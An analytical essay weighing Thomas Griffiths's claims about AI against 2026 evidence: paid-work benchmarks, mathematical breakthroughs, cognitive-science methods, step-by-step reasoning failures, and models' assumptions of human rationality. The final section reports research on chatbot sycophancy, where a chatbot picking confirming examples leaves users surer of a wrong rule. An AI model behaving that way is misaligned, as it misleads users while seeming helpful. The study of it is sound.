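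In his Guardian essay of May 2026, Griffiths predicted that AI would be better than people in some ways and worse in others, because human minds and AI systems developed to solve different problems. He argued that intelligence isn't a single scale, like height, on which AI could overtake people.

But even if intelligence can't be measured on a single scale, AI could surpass people at everything. Suppose a person scores 6 for logic, 8 for conversation and 4 for memory, while an AI system scores 9, 3 and 9. Neither is better overall. If a later system scores 20, 9 and 30, its strengths are still distributed differently from the person's, but it is better at all three. Chess programs already beat people while playing differently from them. They examine far more positions than people can and play moves that no person would consider.

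Critics could also use Griffiths's own framework to argue that removing a limit can't make the best achievable result worse, because a thinker with more time or computing power can always leave it unused. The robot fielder could have used the gaze rule, and would have if the rule had earned it more points. By this reasoning, the best possible AI system should at least match people at any task. Griffiths could answer that training produces a system that does well at what developers trained it on, rather than the best possible system, and that a bias that helps with some problems gets in the way of others.

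Developers also keep fixing errors. Models' accuracy on second-letter acronyms rose from 3% to 99.9% in about a year, and a short program can count letters perfectly. Even if some oddities remain, critics of Griffiths only have to show that they won't matter much, just as people can drive safely even though optical illusions fool them.

People may keep an advantage longest at understanding other people. Someone who has struggled with fractions can more easily guess why a pupil is stuck on them. But pupils and teachers have written a great deal about such difficulties, and a model can learn from what they wrote, so this advantage may not last either.

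### The evidence from paid work

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how much freelance work AI agents can do on their own. It uses 240 real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare an agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The July 2026 result below comes from 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, and the November one from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

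| Date | Best result | Projects acceptable to a client |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Better models account for only part of the rise. In the July tests, a second agent inspected each draft as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, while the other new models had $50. These additions hardly weaken the case against Griffiths, because a second agent that catches mistakes is a fix, just as a program that counts letters is.

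Fable 5.2 still failed on almost six projects in ten, although it solved two open problems in black hole physics before its release. Programming jobs that take people longer tend to be harder for AI, but 新智元 reports that this pattern doesn't hold across the index's more varied projects. This is consistent with Griffiths's view that people and AI don't share a single scale.

Other tests from November 2026 show similar unevenness. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, though two had the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on a test covering eleven fields but called it bad at software engineering.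 Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the business professor Ethan Mollick has called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task about as well as a person.

Griffiths's description of AI as "better in some ways and worse in others" is therefore accurate as of December 2026, but it is less convincing as a forecast. The best score on the index rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, and his argument doesn't identify any kind of project that AI can never do.

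### Whether AI can be original

In the February interview, Griffiths said that language models can do more than reproduce their training data, because they can combine familiar ideas into something new. A postdoctoral researcher in his lab had found that people rated models' ideas for new products as slightly more novel than other people's. People became more creative when asked to use an analogy, such as a toaster based on an octopus's suckers, but the models didn't. Griffiths suggested that the models may already draw on such a wide range of concepts that the analogy adds nothing.

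Griffiths had not seen a model produce anything that people would recognize as a breakthrough. He expected models to be "pretty conservative" because their training favours probable sequences of tokens.

Eight months later OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge had posed in 1991. The conjecture concerns how sharply waves can focus, which may be extreme for a moment but is much milder at a typical moment. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, and the new proof covers every dimension. It also settles the Kakeya conjecture, a famous problem about how little space one needs to turn a needle in every direction. According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破*, the key to the proof was a newly constructed differential equation.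 The proof is clearly a breakthrough, so Griffiths's statement that there had been none is out of date.

His claim that models are conservative needs qualifying as well. OpenAI's models also disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a proposed limit on how quickly any algorithm can determine whether a complicated logical formula can be made true. Most experts believed it, and hundreds of papers relied on it. A system that could only repeat the most common opinion in its training text would have repeated theirs.

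A model can reach such a result even if it favours probable text. The probability of a sequence of tokens is

$$P(x_1,\ldots,x_n) = P(x_1)\,P(x_2 \mid x_1)\cdots P(x_n \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{n-1})$$

Each factor depends on what came before, so every step in a proof can be a likely continuation of the previous steps even when hardly anyone expected the conclusion. Griffiths uses this property to get unusual ideas out of models. He writes a program that puts unlikely combinations into prompts, because the most probable response to a strange prompt may itself be strange.

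AI systems can also take risks more easily in mathematics, because they can try many improbable ideas and discard those that fail a computer check. One day after finding the local smoothing proof, OpenAI had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Nobody has an equivalent for painting, so the mathematical results don't settle whether a model could invent a completely new artistic style instead of blending existing ones, which Griffiths considered an open question.

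OpenAI's manuscripts are easier to reconcile with Griffiths's view that AI may solve problems in ways people don't recognize. OpenAI called them "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organize groups to understand them. But this is weak evidence that AI thinks in an alien way, because mathematicians have sometimes taken years to understand one another's proofs.

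## The case for studying AI with the methods of cognitive science

Griffiths thinks psychologists can help explain AI systems that their builders don't understand. Programmers usually know what a program does because they wrote it. But a language model learns from more text than anyone could read, and stores what it learns in billions of weights that nobody can interpret one by one. Griffiths told the physicist Brian Keating in *Princeton Scientist*, an episode of The INTO THE IMPOSSIBLE Podcast, that this is unfamiliar to computer scientists, but that cognitive scientists have spent about 75 years studying a system they don't understand, the human brain.

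In those 75 years, psychologists have had a lot of practice designing experiments that separate one explanation of a behaviour from another. There is still no agreed theory of the brain, though, so success with AI isn't guaranteed.

### What a score leaves out

On SuperDataScience, Griffiths called benchmarks "an engineering device rather than a scientific device". Someone who wants a system to have an ability collects tasks that require it and reports the percentage the system gets right. A score of 80% helps an engineer compare a new version with the old one, but it doesn't explain why the system fails the other 20% of the tasks. Griffiths's lab designs problems so that the pattern of right and wrong answers points to a cause.

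Griffiths gives the example of counting letters. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when there were 30 letters and 17% when there were 29. A benchmark with equal numbers of both would give it 57% and hide this gap, which the researchers had predicted from how common each number is.

Benchmark designers also tend to choose tasks that people find hard. Ku and colleagues, including Griffiths, prefer to predict from a system's design which tasks will be hard for it, even if a child could do them.

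Still, answering some questions requires a percentage score. A company deciding whether to give an AI agent freelance work needs to know how often the agent succeeds, and it can't learn that from a study of counting errors. Griffiths's criticism applies when people treat a score as evidence of how a system works.

### A method for each level

Ku and colleagues sort the tools of cognitive science by Marr's three levels. At the computational level, researchers can compare a model's answers with the rules of an ideal solution. For any two events, probability theory requires that

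$$P(A) + P(B) - P(A \wedge B) - P(A \vee B) = 0$$

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Suppose a model puts the chance of rain at 60%, of wind at 50%, of both at 40% and of at least one at 80%. The sum is 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.1, so the four answers can't all be right. The experimenter can tell this without knowing anything about the weather. GPT-4's answers break such rules systematically, in much the same way as people's do.

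Research at the algorithmic level tries to find out how a system represents things. Psychologists measure hidden associations by timing how quickly people pair words, because people may not admit to a prejudice if asked. Griffiths and his colleagues adapted this test for language models. When asked directly whether women are poor managers, GPT-4 produced a warning against stereotypes. But when it had to assign words to either "Julia" or "Ben", it often assigned *home*, *parent* and *wedding* to Julia, and *office*, *management* and *salary* to Ben.

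This test may not measure the same thing in a machine. A person's reaction time is informative because it is hard to fake. The model only picks a name, and its choice might reflect only how people write about men and women. The researchers' best answer is that the associations also affected the model's later decisions. A test that predicts what a model does elsewhere is useful even if it doesn't reveal a prejudice in the human sense.

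At the implementation level, researchers can intervene in the network. In activation patching, they run a model on one prompt, save the activity at some point in the network, and insert it at the same point while the model processes another prompt. Suppose a model is completing "The Colosseum is in the city of", and the inserted activity comes from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that part of the network helps determine the city.

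No psychologist can do this so precisely to a person, which raises the question of why anyone should rely on behaviour. One reason is that companies keep the weights of many leading models private, so outsiders can study only what those models do. The companies' own researchers can examine the weights, but they still have to know what to look for. As *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the hardware that runs these models is well understood, but the procedure by which a network reaches a decision is not. Finding the place where a change alters the answer doesn't by itself reveal that procedure.

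Critics are right that intervening inside a network gives better evidence of a cause than behavioural experiments do, because many different procedures can produce the same answers. Behavioural experiments are most useful for discovering what needs explaining and for suggesting explanations that researchers can test inside the network.

### When thinking makes things worse

Griffiths gives AI models tests designed for humans, though he doesn't consider the models human. Such tests can show where the resemblance between models and people ends. He told The INTO THE IMPOSSIBLE Podcast that if a friend could win a gold medal at the International Math Olympiad, you would trust them with all sorts of other things, but that you shouldn't trust an AI system in the same way, because its skills don't carry over between problems as a person's do.

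In *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024), Liu, Geng, Griffiths and colleagues used human failures to predict when step-by-step reasoning would make a model perform worse. Such reasoning usually helps, especially in mathematics, but psychologists have found tasks that people do worse at when they put their thoughts into words. The researchers chose six of these tasks and expected models to share the failures caused by the limits of language, but not those caused by a person's poor memory or lack of training in logic.

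Three tasks involved things that are hard to put into words or to reduce to a rule:

- In the grammar task, a model saw 15 strings of letters that followed a hidden pattern and had to judge whether a new string did too.
- In the face task, it had to find the same person among five pictures of people who all fitted one description.
- In the vehicle task, it had to learn which of two labels belonged to each of ten vehicles, going through the list up to 15 times. One feature predicted the label for eight of the ten, while the licence plate identified each vehicle.

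In the other three tasks, a model had to spot contradictions, estimate how high to fill one cup so that its water would reach the rim at the same tilt as another cup's, and choose the best of four apartments from a long list of features. Results on these three varied between models, while GPT-4o's results on the first three were typical.

| Task | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
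| Hidden grammar | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Faces | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Vehicles (times through the list) | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Contradictions (one of three sets) | 53.2% | 93.9% |
| Tilting cups | 38% | 40% |
| Apartments (clearest choices) | 80% | 87% |

The vehicle task produced an informative error. When GPT-4o reasoned first, its score stalled at about eight vehicles out of ten, exactly the number that the tempting rule gets right. Like people who try to explain what they see, it kept looking for a general rule when it only had to remember ten licence plates. Reasoning no longer hurt its performance once the researchers firmly told it to match the plates.

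The apartment task shows that a test can measure different things in people and machines. In the original experiment, people saw each of 48 statements for four seconds, so the task strained their memory. The models could access every statement throughout and only needed to add up the good and bad points. Liu and colleagues therefore advise checking which human limits a model shares before predicting that it will fail. They acknowledge that their changes to the tasks may have removed some of the human effects.

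Their method still did better than picking tasks at random. They drew 100,000 random samples from 378 earlier comparisons of models with and without step-by-step reasoning, and no sample had as large an average drop as their six tasks. Memorized answers are unlikely to explain the drop, because the researchers generated new grammars and 2,500 new faces, and a model that had seen the answers should have done better.

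Reasoning may not account for all of the largest drop, because the comparison is between two different models. The reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7% on a sample of the grammar problems, while GPT-4o scored 94% when answering directly.

Newer studies have found the same kind of problem on other tasks. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, found that extended thinking helped models understand what a speaker intended but sometimes led them to abandon a correct first answer about everyday physics. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), which tested reasoning about other people's beliefs, models failed more often when they reasoned for longer. Hard questions could cause both the longer reasoning and the failures, but limiting the length of the reasoning also reduced the problem, so the reasoning itself was probably part of the cause. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding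 of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. These studies don't show that current models still fail on hidden grammars or faces, but the general warning that reasoning can hurt performance still applies.

### How rational models expect people to be

Another study Griffiths co-wrote, *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng et al., 2025), asked models to predict people's choices between gambles. It used 9,831 of the problems that Griffiths's group had collected online. The simplest rational strategy is to pick the gamble with the highest expected value, or average payout. A 50% chance of $11 has an expected value of $5.50, so by this standard everyone should prefer it to a certain $5, though many people wouldn't.

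When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with choosing the highest expected value, where 1 would be a perfect match. People's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with choosing the highest expected value. GPT-4o's predictions matched those real choices only moderately, at 0.61. When the researchers asked it to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had done.

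The second experiment went in the other direction, from choices to preferences. It described 47 choices between groups of sweets and asked how much each one revealed about the chooser's liking for one particular sweet. Someone who gives up two other sweets to get it presumably likes it more than someone who had no alternative. Earlier research had found that people make these judgments almost exactly as if others chose rationally. GPT-4o's ranking of the 47 choices correlated with people's at 0.97, and at 0.87 when electric shocks replaced the sweets.

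The models thus seem to have learned how people think others decide rather than how people actually decide. This may explain why a simulated person can seem convincing and still be a poor guide to behaviour. However, Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to predict others' choices between the same gambles, so it isn't clear that a person would have done better than GPT-4o.

Both sets of human data came from earlier studies, so the models might have seen them in training. For the gambles, seeing the data should have made the models' predictions more accurate, so it can't easily explain their failure. It is a bigger concern for the sweets, where the models matched people closely. The researchers shuffled the details and had the models compare two choices at a time, whereas people had ranked all 47. A model could hardly have copied the published ranking, though it might have learned the idea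 that people expect each other to be rational.

Later models may behave differently. Bini and Jin (2026) ran classic experiments on human bias with several generations of models. More advanced models answered more like people in tasks about preferences, but the advanced large models often answered rationally in tasks about beliefs. However, the study tested the models' own answers, and a model can choose as people do without being able to predict people's choices.

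### Working out what people want

A mistaken view of how people decide could make an AI system misjudge what they want. In *Humans* (2019), a talk for Edge, Griffiths imagined a superintelligent system that looks after people and regards them as "cute little pets". It would notice that they haven't cured cancer, but it would be wrong to conclude that they don't want a cure, because the real reason is that their minds are limited. Griffiths compared this to using his small children's very strange behaviour to work out what they wanted. He argued that to interpret people correctly, the system needs a model of what a sensible agent with their limits would do.

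Bayes' rule shows how much depends on that model. In an invented example, a customer buys the first of 40 insurance policies on a website, although an identical one further down costs less. An AI assistant is inferring whether the customer cares about saving money, and it starts with a 90% probability that they do.

| Assistant's assumption | Chance of this purchase if the customer cares | Chance if they don't | Belief that the customer cares |
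|---|---|---|---|
| People compare every policy | 0.01 | 0.5 | 15% |
| People look at only a few | 0.4 | 0.5 | 88% |

The assistant would stop looking for bargains for the customer under the first assumption, but would offer to compare the other 39 policies under the second.

Limited computation can't explain every bad choice. After the talk, Robert Axelrod pointed out that people eat too much sugar even when they know it is bad for them, and Griffiths agreed that his account doesn't cover all such behaviour. An AI system therefore can't easily tell whether someone who takes a second slice of cake really wants it or gave in to temptation. If it treats every choice as a true preference, it will help people do things they regret, but if it too readily classifies choices as mistakes, it will overrule them.

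### Why flattery misleads even a rational person

Griffiths told the INTO THE IMPOSSIBLE Podcast that sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, is a major problem. He worries less about hallucinations (invented facts), because someone who knows the subject can usually catch them. Sycophancy can mislead people without any false statements. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that even a perfectly rational person would become more confident without getting closer to the truth if they didn't realize that the chatbot was choosing its evidence to suit them.

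Their example comes from a classic psychology experiment in which people have to discover the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. Suppose the true rule is "even numbers", but someone who has seen 2-4-6 gives that rule only a 20% chance and "numbers that go up by two" an 80% chance. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose there are 100 possible sequences of even numbers, ten of which go up by two, and that every sequence that fits a rule is equally likely under it.

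The person tells a chatbot that the numbers go up by two, and the chatbot offers another example that fits, such as 8-10-12. This sequence has a probability of 0.1 if the numbers go up by two and 0.01 if they only have to be even. Multiplying these by the person's initial beliefs in the two rules gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002, so belief in the wrong rule rises from 80% to 98%. The example does follow the true rule, but it gives no evidence about which rule is true, because the chatbot would have picked one like it in either case.

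If 100 such people each name a rule with a probability that matches their belief in it, we can expect 80 to say "up by two", the wrong rule. They see an example that fits and become 98% sure of that rule. The other 20 say "even numbers" and see a random even sequence. For two of them, the sequence happens to go up by two, so they also become 98% sure of the wrong rule. The other 18 rule it out. The average belief in the wrong rule is still 80% (82 × 98% ÷ 100).

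This holds for any set of hypotheses. If *h\** is the hypothesis a person names and *d* is the example the chatbot gives in response, the average belief in a hypothesis *h* afterwards is

$$\sum_d \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(d \mid h')\,P(h')} \; \sum_{h^*} P(d \mid h^*)\,P(h^*) = \sum_d P(d \mid h)\,P(h) = P(h)$$

The fraction is Bayes' rule. The sum after it is the probability that the chatbot produces *d*, which equals the denominator of the fraction, so the two cancel and leave the belief the person started with. A chatbot that ignored the guess and picked even sequences at random would immediately show 90 of the 100 people that the numbers needn't go up by two.

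Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction on 557 people, who saw 2-4-6 and then two more sequences from a chatbot running GPT-5.1. After each sequence, the participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
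| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A chatbot with no special instructions had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often. Most of them still failed, but they had learned to doubt their first idea. In a fifth group, the chatbot praised people's thinking but had no instructions about sequences, and 11.8% of people found the rule. Praise therefore doesn't seem to be the main problem, which fits the theory that the harm comes from how the chatbot selects evidence.

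The task was abstract, took about five minutes and had nothing at stake, so the size of the effect may not carry over to politics or health. The difference in discovery between confirming and contradicting people's guesses was also small enough to be due to chance. The mathematical argument is independent of the experiment, but it assumes people take the chatbot's examples as a fair sample. Someone who knew they weren't could discount them, or ask for examples that would prove their own guess wrong.

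A chatbot that never changed its answers in response to users would be no better, because users often have information that it lacks. If someone mentions a symptom they had left out, a medical chatbot should change its answer. *BASIL* (2025) therefore uses Bayes' rule to calculate how much new information should shift a chatbot's answer, and counts only further shifts towards the user's opinion as sycophancy.
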